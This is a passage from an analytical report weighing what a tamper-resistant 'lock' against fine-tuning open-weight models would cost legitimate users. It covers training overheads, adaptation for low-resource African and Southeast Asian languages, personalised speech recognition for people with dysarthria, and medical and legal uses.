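The lock also makes adapters harder to train. Corrections for an adapter still have to travel back through the chains, even though the chains' weights stay fixed. At the standard batch size, the intermediate results alone would take about 70 gigabytes of memory. With recomputation, adapter training fitted into memory but only got the loss down to 2.64. Some of that shortfall may come from the adapters rather than the lock, because the paper compares them only with full fine-tuning of the original model.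 Still, the clinic could no longer count on its cheapest method.

### Other tasks and larger models

The lock was stronger on Qwen3-1.7B, which is about three times the size. The locked model needed 10 times as many tokens as the original, which works out to at least 13.3 times the computation, and it took 189 times as much processor time.

Sakamoto and colleagues also trained models of up to 8 billion weights from scratch, then fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions on six kinds of data. The table shows the results for the largest model.

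| Fine-tuning data | Tokens, locked ÷ original | Processor time in unoptimised code, locked ÷ original |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.4 | 40 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Computer code | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| Harmful questions and answers | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Everyday instructions | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 0.9 | 14.7 |

In the rows for harmful answers and everyday instructions, the processor times are what each model needed to reach its own best result, and the locked model's best was slightly worse. In the other rows, both models reached the same standard.

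The lock slowed harmful training by a factor of 16.9 and training on everyday instructions by a factor of 16.5. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that "users fine-tuning for inoffensive applications pay a higher cost".

The clinic's letters most resemble the everyday instructions, so its half-hour job would take 16.5 times the processor time, or about eight hours. That is tolerable for a single run, but twenty trial runs to find good settings would take a week instead of ten hours. Continued pretraining on the archive is closer to the Wikipedia test. It would take 55 days in unoptimised code instead of 33 hours, and more than four days even at the minimum of 3.1 times the computation.

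The same factor therefore matters more for large projects than for small ones. Casper and colleagues estimate that removing a model's refusals costs tens of dollars at most, so a hundredfold increase would raise an attacker's bill to no more than a few thousand dollars. The same increase could add months to a project that teaches a model a new field. A general lock would also slow attackers who need long training runs, for instance to teach a model dangerous knowledge it lacks, more than those who only remove refusals. If a general lock achieved Henderson and colleagues' goal for every task, making adaptation as costly as starting from scratch, it would end fine-tuning for the clinic.

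### The bill for people who only run the model

Locking also made the Qwen models less knowledgeable. Sakamoto and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. The larger models lost more. The 1.7-billion-weight model fell from 55.4% to 48.5%, and the 8-billion-weight model fell from 73.0% to 58.1%, so a clinic using the 8-billion-weight model would lose about 15 points before doing any training of its own.

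A developer locking its own model might do better. Apple's team did not have Qwen's training data, so it trained the locked models to match the originals on other web text, and it used no more text for the large model than for the small one. Training the chains of Qwen3-0.6B for three times as long restored its original accuracy at predicting Wikipedia text. When the team locked models it had pretrained itself, using their original pretraining data, no benchmark score fell by more than three points. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU even before locking, so the results don't show whether a lock can preserve expert knowledge. The 15-point loss may be avoidable, but no published result demonstrates this for a capable model.

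The slowdown depends on how people use the model. With specially written software, the locked 8-billion-weight Qwen model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process 32,000 tokens in one long prompt, and 2.35 times as long when the tokens were split into 32 short prompts. For a single note of about 500 tokens, it took 4.8 times as long. On a fast data-centre processor, that might mean a tenth of a second instead of a fiftieth, which nobody at the clinic would notice.

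The slowdown could be worse when the model writes the letter, because it produces one token at a time and each has to pass through thousands of thin layers in sequence. The paper gives no whole-model timings for this stage, but it reports that the slowdown is greatest when the model handles few tokens at once. The fast software was built for Nvidia's data-centre processors, so users with other hardware could wait much longer until someone writes fast software for theirs. In ordinary code, a forward pass through the locked 0.6-billion-weight model took 11.6 times as long as through the original.

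Developers can choose shorter chains. With 35 thin layers per chain instead of 143, the 8-billion-weight model took only 1.04 to 1.24 times as long to read the same 32,000 tokens. In a test on a 1.7-billion-weight model, chain length barely affected the best loss that fine-tuning could reach. When a single layer of a different design replaced each feed-forward part, fine-tuning fell short by the same amount. Long chains mainly add processor time, while the change of design seems to cause the worse final result. Shorter chains could therefore remove most of the delay for people who only run the model, while people who train it would still get a worse result.

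### What the tests leave open

No published DLR-Lock experiment fine-tunes a model with more than 8 billion weights. The 8-billion-weight models in the fine-tuning tests were also weak for their size, because Apple had trained them on only 140 billion tokens. The locked Qwen model of that size did not go through the fine-tuning test because locking had already made it noticeably worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which would have made the comparison unfair. The lock seems to get stronger as Qwen models grow, but the models trained from scratch show no such trend on Wikipedia text, and on everyday instructions the difference in tokens shrank with size. Neither pattern reliably predicts how strong the lock would be on a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

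The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. The Qwen fine-tuning tests all used WikiText, and only the models trained from scratch were tested on a wider range of tasks. Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text, not whether its output is good enough to use, such as a letter a doctor would sign. They also don't test the most demanding kinds of adaptation, such as learning a language or specialist vocabulary the model barely knows. The locked model learned the sentiment task in about as few steps as the original, but it already had most of the skill it needed, and teaching it something new might be much harder.

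Sakamoto and colleagues also made all the locks with one collection of web text, Nemotron-CC. The locked Qwen3-0.6B predicted text from that collection as well as the original model did, but it scored lower on exams. If a language is rare in the text a developer uses for locking, the locked model might start out worse in that language and be harder to improve. The researchers did not test this.

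## What does adaptation add for languages that models serve poorly?

Adaptation adds most where the general model is weakest. One open-weight model could barely translate most of Uganda's languages, but after training on Ugandan text it beat the leading models of 2025 in 24 of 31 languages. Where a model already handles a language fairly well, the gain can be close to nothing. Closed models have also improved, and in a 2026 test of twelve Southeast Asian languages the best of them outscored the adapted open models on every task.

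### Too little text

A model learns a language from the text its developer collects, mostly from the web. Basque ranks about 50th among languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with roughly a thousandth as much text as English, according to *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025). Many languages have far less. Developers pretrain models on trillions of tokens, but *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined three large text collections for the 20 African languages with the most material and found 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 258 million of Yoruba and 92 million of Tswana.

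The text also tends to cover fewer subjects, so a model may learn everyday vocabulary but not the words for fractions or tenancy law. When text in a language is scarce, a model can also mistake its words for those of a larger related language. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics problems in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines in which *lawas* means "week". In Cebuano, a related language, the same word means "body", and some of the models' failed answers discussed health instead of time.

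### Too many tokens

A tokenizer is the fixed list of tokens a model can read and write, together with the rules for cutting text into them. Developers build it before pretraining by merging letter sequences that occur often in a sample of text. Common English words therefore each get their own token, while the tokenizer cuts words from rarer languages into several short pieces, sometimes single bytes.

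Suppose a sentence has 20 words in each of two languages. If the first language takes 1.3 tokens a word and the second takes 4, the sentence is 26 tokens long in the first and 80 in the second, or 3.1 times as many. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so at $2.50 per million tokens, a million such sentences cost $65 to process in the first language and $200 in the second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes half a second to write the sentence in the first language and 1.6 seconds in the second.

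The difference also reduces how many words fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 98,000 words of the first language and 32,000 of the second. A clinic could fit a patient's 60,000-word file into the window in the first language but not the second.

Real languages vary even more. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran parallel texts through GPT-5's tokenizer and counted 1.22 tokens per word for English, 2.75 for Zulu and 8.97 for Amharic. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models split text the same way, so people who run those models themselves need the same extra tokens. Somide treats the ratio of tokens per word between two languages as the ratio of their costs, which overstates the extra cost for a language like Zulu, where one word often expresses what takes several in English. Han and colleagues avoid this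 problem by comparing token counts for the same content. They found that Lao needs almost seven times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.3 times as many with Gemini 3 Pro's.

The penalty therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. For Ukrainian court decisions, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports 2.43 tokens per word with Llama 4 and 3.90 with Qwen 3. Newer tokenizers help some languages a great deal. Gemma 4's tokenizer cuts the ratio of Amharic tokens to English tokens from 7.4 to 2.5, but text in N'Ko, a West African script, still takes almost nine times as many tokens per word as English. Somide points out that users cannot reduce the number of tokens without changing the model.

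Extra tokens also make training more expensive. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token, doubling the tokens roughly doubles the cost. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that it quadruples the cost, but that assumes the whole cost grows with the square of the text's length. Only part of the computation grows that way, and only within a single passage.

### The usual remedy

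A team that wants to improve a model in its own language can start by extending the vocabulary. A language model stores a row of numbers for every token, so each new token needs a new row. A simple approach is to start with the average of the rows for the tokens that the new one replaces, then adjust it through training. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) describes a tokenizer for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, that was extended to cover Ukrainian better. Each token holds about 50% more text, and the model processes Ukrainian almost 50% faster. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, propose a smaller change for scripts in which even one character takes several tokens. They give each such character its own token. In tests on 12 languages with a small Llama model, the shorter token sequences often produced internal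 results similar to those from the original sequences.

Many teams skip this step and go straight to continued pretraining, which produces most of the improvement. The main danger is that the model loses older skills as it learns the new language. Yu and colleagues saw this when they trained Gemma 3 12B only on ordinary text, most of it in African languages. Translation improved sharply, but accuracy in those languages fell from 24.1% to 23.8% on mathematics problems and from 48.2% to 46.7% on general knowledge.

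Their remedy was a broader mixture that included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, two billion of computer code and mathematics, and 324 million that GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 African languages. With the full mixture, the mathematics score rose to 30.9% and the knowledge score recovered to 48.5%. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) had similar success mixing African-language text with English educational material. They then translated 200 million tokens of that material into Swahili and concluded that most of the benefit came from its content rather than from its being in English.

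The next step is instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. Few languages have enough of these examples. Sainz and colleagues found no large, good set in Basque, so they had a Llama model write a million examples in English and then translated them. They trained 17 versions of a model with 8 billion weights on different combinations of data. Versions that had never trained on plain Basque text did worse, whatever other data they were trained on. Starting from a model that could already follow instructions in English worked better than teaching a model Basque and instruction-following together.

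Finally, native speakers test the result. For Basque, 1,680 people compared pairs of answers and recorded 12,890 preferences. Adding instruction examples raised the models' ratings in these comparisons by nearly 100 points, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, but barely changed their exam scores.

### Three projects in figures

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, built Sunflower for about 40 languages spoken in Uganda. Much of the text it needed was not online, so it scanned out-of-print books and dictionaries and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025, *Sunflower*). The cleaned text came to 750 million characters, which is tiny by the standards of the field. Continued pretraining of the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 took eight hours on eight processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that costs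 less than $200, not counting trial runs or collecting the text.

The model's average score across 31 languages rose from 2.85 to 14.38 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one. That is still low, but for most of these languages nothing better existed. When the team asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, a smaller Sunflower model explained the procedure, while ChatGPT misread it as a question about the distance between two places.

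Sunflower gained less in general knowledge. Its average on a multiple-choice exam in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili rose from 28.2% to 41.7%. Guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4o had scored 64.8%. Volunteers found that the model invented facts, didn't understand slang, and sometimes answered in a related language. The team wrote new training examples to correct faults the volunteers reported.

The Basque project, Latxa, trained its models on 3.5 billion tokens of Basque. Its largest version, which started from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, averaged 77.5% on nine Basque tests, up from 68.1% for the original model but below GPT-4o (81.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (85.5%). On questions about local culture, training raised the score from 53.5% to 77.7%, above GPT-4o's 74.8%. Basque speakers rated Latxa's language about as highly as that of the two closed models but preferred the closed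 models' content.

Yu and colleagues trained several open-weight models on the same 25 billion tokens, so their study provides the best evidence on how the choice of starting model affects the results. Their scores are averages over seven tasks, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension, in the languages the models were trained on.

| Adapted model | Starting model | Text added | Processor time | Score before | Score after |
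|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 0.75 billion characters | 64 hours | 2.85 | 14.38 |
| Latxa | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.5 billion tokens | 39,879 hours for all 19 models in the study | 68.1 | 77.5 |
| AfriqueQwen | Qwen 3, 14 billion | 25 billion tokens | About 1,500 hours | 40.3 | 63.6 |
| AfriqueLlama | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25 billion tokens | About 800 hours | 35.3 | 49.4 |
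| AfriqueGemma | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 25 billion tokens | About 1,300 hours | 54.8 | 58.8 |

Scores are comparable only among the three Afrique models. Their processor times are estimates from the six-operations rule, for a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Yu and colleagues also tested Lugha-Llama, which started from the same Llama model as AfriqueLlama and scored 45.9.

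The adapted Qwen model beat an unadapted Gemma model almost twice its size, which scored 60.7. Qwen 3 had little official support for African languages, so general ability seems to matter more than familiarity with a language when choosing a model to adapt.

### When adaptation adds little

Gemma 3 12B had the highest scores in the African languages before training and gained only four points. Almost all of its improvement came from translation and mathematics. Reading comprehension stayed the same, topic classification fell from 79.2% to 75.1%, and its average in Swahili, the best-served language, slipped from 66.8% to 66.3%. Its scores also fell by 5.7 points in English and 2.5 in French after training. Llama lost more, with English falling from 68.1% to 60.6%. A clinic that works in two languages may not benefit from a small gain in one if the model gets worse in the other.

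SEA-LION, from the research programme AI Singapore, is a similar case. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions for 11 languages, made with continued pretraining, several rounds of instruction tuning, and model merging, which blends the weights of separately trained models. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the fourth generation includes a 27-billion-weight model adapted from Gemma. Han and colleagues compared that model with Gemma 3 27B. In the eight languages with the least text, SEA-LION scored 83.8% in mathematics and Gemma scored 83.6%, while both scored 71.5% in science. SEA-LION was slightly better at answering questions about a passage and slightly worse at summaries. Differences this small don't support Han and colleagues' description of regional training as a vital strategy when the starting model is as multilingual as Gemma.

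Ukrainian may be in the same position. *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) reports that MamayLM, a model adapted from Gemma 3 12B, matches or beats Llama 3.1 70B on Ukrainian tasks with about a sixth of the weights. Some of that performance may come from Gemma itself. Before any adaptation, Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of questions correctly on a Ukrainian reading test in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*. For a language in this position, faster processing from a better tokenizer may be more useful than another point or two of accuracy.

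Adaptation also rarely helps with languages outside the training text. Yu and colleagues adapted a small Qwen 3.5 model to 20 African languages and tested it on five others: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Its average score on those five was 32.0, compared with 32.3 before adaptation. When the team added text in those five languages and 25 more, that average rose to 48.6, with no loss in the original 20. Somebody therefore has to collect text and train a model for each language, or at least for each group of languages.

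### Have the newest general models closed the gap?

Critics could say that this adaptation work is becoming unnecessary because the best general models now handle many of these languages without special training. Han and colleagues' results, published in October 2026, largely support this for Southeast Asia. Professional translators translated five kinds of test into 12 languages. The table shows averages for the eight with the least text: Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese.

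| Task | Gemma 3 27B | SEA-LION v4 27B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 83.6 | 83.8 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| Science exams | 71.5 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Questions about a passage | 73.9 | 74.4 | 65.8 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
| Summaries | 29.7 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Translation errors (lower is better) | 6.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

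Gemini 3.7 Flash did almost as well in these languages as in English, where it scored 99.2% in mathematics and 86.5% in science. GPT-5.6 Luna scored low on passages mostly because it paraphrased when the test required an exact quotation. For open models, the gap remains widest in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which have their own scripts, and in Ilocano, where Gemma 3 27B solved only 68.8% of the mathematics problems.

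The comparison probably overstates how far open models lag today. The general ones that Han and colleagues chose date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones score higher before adaptation. In Yu and colleagues' tests on African languages, adaptation raised the score of Qwen 3 with 4 billion weights by 23 points, from 31.5 to 54.9, but raised that of Qwen 3.5 of the same size by only 11, from 46.0 to 57.1. If that trend continues, adaptation will matter less each year for the 20 or so African languages with the most text.

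General models also do worse at longer tasks than at exam questions. *LoWAgent* (2026) tests models that operate websites for users, in English and five other languages. The best Gemini model completed 86.4% of the text tasks in English. Even closed models, including GPT-6, did worse in the languages with less text. Most models' scores dropped furthest in Amharic, and open models' scores dropped much further than those of closed models.

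There is hardly any evidence for smaller languages. *Nsanku* (2026) covers 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major multilingual translation benchmark. Sunflower's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from October 2025, and no published test seems to compare Sunflower with the closed models of late 2026. Those models may well have overtaken it in Luganda or Acholi. They are less likely to have caught up in languages whose text exists mainly in printed books and radio archives, because a developer abroad would first have to find that material.

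A better closed model also doesn't help users who need to run the model themselves, such as the clinic or a school without a reliable internet connection. Their alternative to an adapted open model is the best unadapted open model that fits on their computer. For Ugandan languages, the gap between the two was still very large in 2025. Gemma 3 27B scored 1.79 on the translation test where Sunflower scored 14.38.

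### What a general lock would do to this work

Continued pretraining would be affected most, because it uses by far the most tokens. DLR-Lock's factors for Wikipedia articles are 40 in ordinary code and at least 3.1 with perfect software. If these applied to the projects above, their computing bills would change as follows, again at $3 per processor-hour.

| Project | Unlocked | Locked, perfect software | Locked, ordinary software |
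|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, 32 billion weights | $190 | $600 | $7,700 |
| AfriqueQwen, 14 billion weights | $4,400 | $14,000 | $176,000 |

A well-funded laboratory could handle the increase in the middle column. The increase in the right-hand column would probably end most projects of this kind, and it covers only one successful run. Before theirs, Yu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, three passage lengths and several mixtures of data. For a language the model barely knows, the factors may be even higher. A lock like SpecDef, which makes ordinary training break down, could stop such projects altogether.

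Vocabulary extension uses less data, but locking would still make it harder. The new rows sit at the very start of the model, so the corrections they need have to pass back through every locked layer. Instruction tuning would be affected least, since training on a few thousand examples takes little time even with 16 times the usual compute. Testing by native speakers involves no training, but it is only useful if the team can fix the problems the testers find. With a locked model, each round of fixes would be slower and more expensive.

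Teams that can't fine-tune a model can still change how they prompt it. Han and colleagues found that models often do better when a prompt asks them to reason in English. Asking SEA-LION to write a summary in English and then translate it raised its score in the eight less-served languages by 4.4 points, or about a sixth. This needs no training, so it would work on a locked model. But the model must already understand the language, and ChatGPT failed to understand the question about passports.

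A team could also choose a different model. If only Qwen were locked, Yu and colleagues could have adapted Gemma 3 12B, which scored about five points lower than Qwen on their African-language tests. If Gemma were locked as well, they would have had to use Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 14 points lower than Qwen. Locking one model family would therefore be a setback for these languages, but locking all the strong ones would leave their speakers with whatever the original developers chose to support.

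## What does adaptation add for disabled people?

Training a speech recogniser on a few hours of one person's recordings can make it usable in conversation, even if it previously got a third or more of their words wrong. Most of the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning open-weight models for people whose speech strangers struggle to understand. Families and charities can now do this work on ordinary computers, but a general lock against fine-tuning would obstruct it. They could still use older, unlocked models, which have so far been slow to become outdated.

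### Speech that strangers can't follow

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech because of damage to the nervous system. It doesn't affect a person's ability to think or understand language. Its causes include cerebral palsy, strokes, Parkinson's disease and ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement.

Speech recognisers learn mostly from people whose speech is unimpaired. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3, an open-weight recogniser, on about five million hours of audio, but very little of it probably contains impaired speech. Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy, found that Whisper made too many mistakes with his speech to be practical.

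Strangers also have trouble understanding Condado's speech, as he and Fernando Lobo explain in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026). When Lobo taught Condado more than 25 years ago, he could not follow Condado's questions, and a classmate had to interpret. Today Lobo understands him almost perfectly. Condado's speech therefore has regular patterns that a listener can learn, and the two men reasoned that a model could learn them too.

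### Counting the errors

Researchers usually measure recognisers by word error rate, which compares the transcript with what the person said. If S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the person said, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone asks "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser outputs "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word out of five, so its error rate is 20%. Another outputs "how to spell exercise", which has one wrong word and one missing, so its error rate is 40%.

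This example from *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness of the measure, because the transcript with more errors is easier to understand. Extra words can also push the rate above 100%. Some researchers now prefer character error rate, which applies the same formula to letters. The Speech Accessibility Project made it the main measure in its 2026 competition because it agrees better with human judgement.

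### Training on many speakers

A team can train a speech recogniser on recordings from many people with impaired speech, so that it works better for new users who haven't recorded anything themselves. This takes a large collection of recordings, and until recently the largest suitable public one in English held 22 hours from 16 speakers. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, supported by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had enrolled nearly 2,000 people to contribute recordings by May 2026.

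For its 2025 competition, the project used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The final test included only speakers and sentences absent from the training data. The best unadapted model, an older version of Whisper, had a word error rate of 17.8%. The winning team reached 8.1% by fine-tuning Parakeet, an open-weight recogniser from Nvidia with 1.1 billion weights. All the leading entries that Zheng and colleagues describe were fine-tuned versions of Parakeet or Whisper. About three quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the result is weaker evidence for other conditions.

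The 2026 competition had a larger and more balanced collection of speech recordings. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry trained on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers. The entry's word error rate was 11.7%, compared with 21.5% for the organisers' baseline.

Fine-tuning helped most for the speakers who were hardest to recognise. On sentences that were not in the training data, it removed 41% of their character errors, compared with 20% for the speakers who were easiest to recognise. But the hardest group's character error rate was still 30.6%, down from 51.9%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that new speakers' error rates were much lower on sentences the model had already trained on (2.6%) than on other sentences (6.4%), so tests that reuse training sentences can make a system seem more accurate than it is.

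### Tuning to one person

People whose speech is still hard for a model to recognise can tune it to their own recordings, though the tuned model rarely works well for anyone else. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) tuned a small Whisper model to each of eight speakers with dysarthria. For one speaker, the model tuned to their own speech got 55.9% of words wrong, while the models tuned to the other seven speakers got between 75.0% and 91.5% wrong.

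Without adaptation, the average error rate for the eight speakers was 70.9%. Training on other speakers with dysarthria reduced it to 49.3%, and training only on a person's own recordings reduced it to 36.5%. Combining the two reduced it to 32.6%, but that figure uses the best of several starting models for each person. Averaged over all the starting models, the combination did no better than personal recordings alone.

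Condado recorded 765 sentences, or 3 hours and 22 minutes of speech, with a webcam microphone. He trained an adapter for Whisper on a desktop Mac, and Lobo wrote 100 new sentences to test it. The word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Some of the remaining errors don't matter, because Condado's phone app reads the transcript aloud, and a listener can't hear the difference between "ice cream" and "I scream". He uses the app to order coffee and explain research ideas, but it works noticeably worse in noisy places.

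In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026) worked with a German speaker whose dysarthria comes from a brain disease. Whisper's error rate fell from 128.4% to 15.8% after fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of recordings, and to 9.7% with all 98.6 hours.

| Training recordings | Tested on | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 369 people, 290 hours (2025 competition) | New speakers | 17.8% | 8.1% |
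| Over 1,100 people, about 950 hours (2026 competition) | New speakers | 21.5% | 11.7% |
| Other speakers, then the person's own; 132 minutes in all | Eight English speakers | 70.9% | 32.6% |
| Own recordings, 3.4 hours | One Portuguese speaker | 30.4% | 12.4% |
| Own recordings, 1.4 hours | One German speaker | 128.4% | 15.8% |
| Own recordings, 98.6 hours | One German speaker | 128.4% | 9.7% |

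The tests differ too much to compare one row with another, and the studies of individuals are very small. They also mostly tested speech that people read aloud, which is easier to recognize. The German speaker, for example, read sentences from fairy tales. On speech from everyday use of an app, the model trained on 1.4 hours of recordings still had an error rate of 38.0%, and training on 22.5 hours reduced it to 16.1%.

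That is a lot to ask of someone who finds speaking tiring, and the German speaker needed long breaks. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025), a Hungarian study, found that recordings from before an illness helped little and that adding synthetic speech that imitated the speaker's dysarthria worked better.

### Could a better prompt replace training?

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) found in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* that telling a model about a speaker's condition rarely improved its transcription. If it had worked, a lock would matter much less, because users could describe their condition in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The researchers tested ten models that accept both sound and text, adding the speaker's diagnosis to the prompt, then clinicians' ratings of the speech.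 This made almost no difference to some models and made others worse. One improved, but only because it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it. But training adapters on recordings from several hundred people cut the error rate of Voxtral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion weights, from 13.9% to 6.7%.

Putting a speaker's recordings in the prompt can reduce speech recognition errors without training the model on that speaker. In *The Universal Personalizer* (2025), Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that they had already fine-tuned on impaired speech from many other people. Adding 19 of a speaker's recordings with transcripts to the prompt cut its error rate from 16.3% to 9.5%. The ordinary version improved only from 35.8% to 26.8%. On a smaller test, separately trained personal models still did better than prompting,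 with an error rate of 11.3% against 13.9%. Prompting could therefore spare each user a training run, provided somebody with an unlocked model does the shared training first.

### Signing, reading and typing

Serving people with other disabilities also requires data that general models are rarely trained on. Sign languages have their own grammar, and a translation model has to track a signer's hands, face and body on video. Someone with limited movement in one hand may sign in a way that no general dataset includes.

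Easy-to-read text uses short sentences and familiar words for people with intellectual disabilities. General models can already simplify text on request, so fine-tuning may add less here. An organisation could still fine-tune a model on texts its own readers have tested, so that its output matches what they find clear.

Some people who can't speak clearly type what they want to say and have a computer read it aloud. Years ago, Condado built a program like this that completed words for him, but typing still took too long for a natural conversation. A model fine-tuned on a person's past messages might predict whole phrases, including the names of friends and carers. Gains in speech recognition don't show how well this would work, but a general lock on fine-tuning would make it harder to find out.

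### What a lock would change

Condado and Lobo estimate that another family could repeat their project with a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of processor time. If DLR-Lock slowed this training by a factor of 16.5, as it did for everyday instructions, two days would become about a month. Condado also compared four adapter sizes and three learning rates, and each of those trials would take longer too. With SpecDef, the training would fail, and few families would know why. The published tests of both methods used text and image models, so these are rough guesses for speech.

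A lock could also slow the finished aid. Condado's app takes 1.85 seconds on average to speak his words aloud. DLR-Lock made a small text model 11.6 times slower in ordinary code. If that slowdown applied to the app's whole delay, a listener would wait more than 20 seconds for each reply. Faster software exists, but it was not built for Macs like Condado's.

Adapters, the cheapest option, may not be enough for people with the most unusual speech. For the German speaker, they performed 15% to 39% worse than fine-tuning all the weights. People whose illness progresses may also have to retrain their model as their speech changes, and would pay the extra cost of full fine-tuning each time.

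Small organisations would face the same problem. The Centre for Digital Language Inclusion, part of University College London, publishes Whisper models tuned to impaired speech in Kenyan Swahili and in Kenyan and Ugandan English. A related project in Ghana had research support and a $40,000 grant from Google, according to the news site MyJoyOnline. After paying for recordings, a team with that budget would have little left for a much larger computing bill.

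Many users also have good reason to keep the work on their own machines. A recording of impaired speech can identify a person and reveal a health condition, and European law has stricter rules for health data. Privacy laws prevent the Speech Accessibility Project from recruiting in Illinois, Texas and Washington. Condado's recordings never left computers he controls, but hosted fine-tuning would require him to send them to a company.

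The safety case for locking a speech recogniser is weak, since turning speech into text gives an attacker little help with weapons or hacking. But newer systems such as Voxtral-Small combine speech recognition with a general language model. A developer that locked the general model for safety could also make the speech system built on it harder to adapt.

### Built-in features and older models

Large firms could make some of this adaptation unnecessary. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reports that Microsoft used the project's recordings to improve its Azure speech service, and that accuracy rose by 18% to 60% depending on the speaker's disability. Users get such improvements without recording anything or owning a powerful computer. For an English speaker with mild dysarthria, these improvements may be enough.

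Firms can also withdraw a service or limit who may use it. Google's Project Relate built a personal speech recogniser from 500 phrases that users had to record and upload. According to Google's *Help center*, the app is not accepting new users, and it was only ever available to English-speaking adults with Android devices in ten countries.

Google has the largest collection of impaired speech, with more than 1.5 million recordings from about 3,000 people, but only its own researchers can train on it. *Project Euphonia* (Martin, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to extend the collection beyond English, which had reached 76 Japanese speakers, 38 Spanish, 14 French and 4 Hindi. Google also publishes free tools for tuning open models to impaired speech in any language. These tools would be much less useful if the models were locked.

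Existing copies of Whisper and Parakeet would stay unlocked even if developers locked future models, and newer models have not clearly overtaken them. For the German speaker, Whisper beat Qwen3-ASR, a 2026 recogniser whose error rates were 14% to 16% after training on all the recordings. Nguyen and colleagues compared several public recognisers for the 2026 competition and chose the same Parakeet model that had won the year before. In Moure and colleagues' tests of unadapted models, Qwen3-ASR led Whisper by only one percentage point.

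A lock on new models would therefore do these users little harm at first. The harm would grow if later models became much better at transcribing conversation in noisy rooms, or small enough to run offline on a phone. It would probably come sooner for people who speak a language that Whisper handles badly, because they need a model that works well in their language before it can be fine-tuned on their voice.

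## What does adaptation add in medicine and law?

Further training helps most on narrow tasks with labelled examples, such as classifying court opinions or extracting findings from radiology reports. On tasks like these, small open-weight models have matched or beaten much larger closed ones. Training a model on medicine in general often adds little and can make the model worse. Hospitals and law firms also want local models for privacy, cost and control, but a lock puts those benefits at risk only where a model needs retraining to be useful.

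### What has to be local

Doctors in different countries follow different treatment guidelines, prescribe drugs under different names and see different diseases. A fever suggests malaria in one country and flu in another. Patients also describe their health in everyday words that rarely appear in textbooks. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) tested how well models could judge traits such as anxiety and health literacy from Swahili texts. The models scored at least 20% to 30% lower on a standard measure than an older English model had on a similar English test.

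Law varies more from place to place than medicine does. A statute applies in one country, a precedent binds only certain courts, and courts have their own forms. *LegalMidm* (2026), for example, describes a Korean model specialised for work such as complaints and petitions. Ordinary words also have technical meanings in law. When a US court "distinguishes" a precedent, it explains why the precedent doesn't apply to the case, without overturning it.

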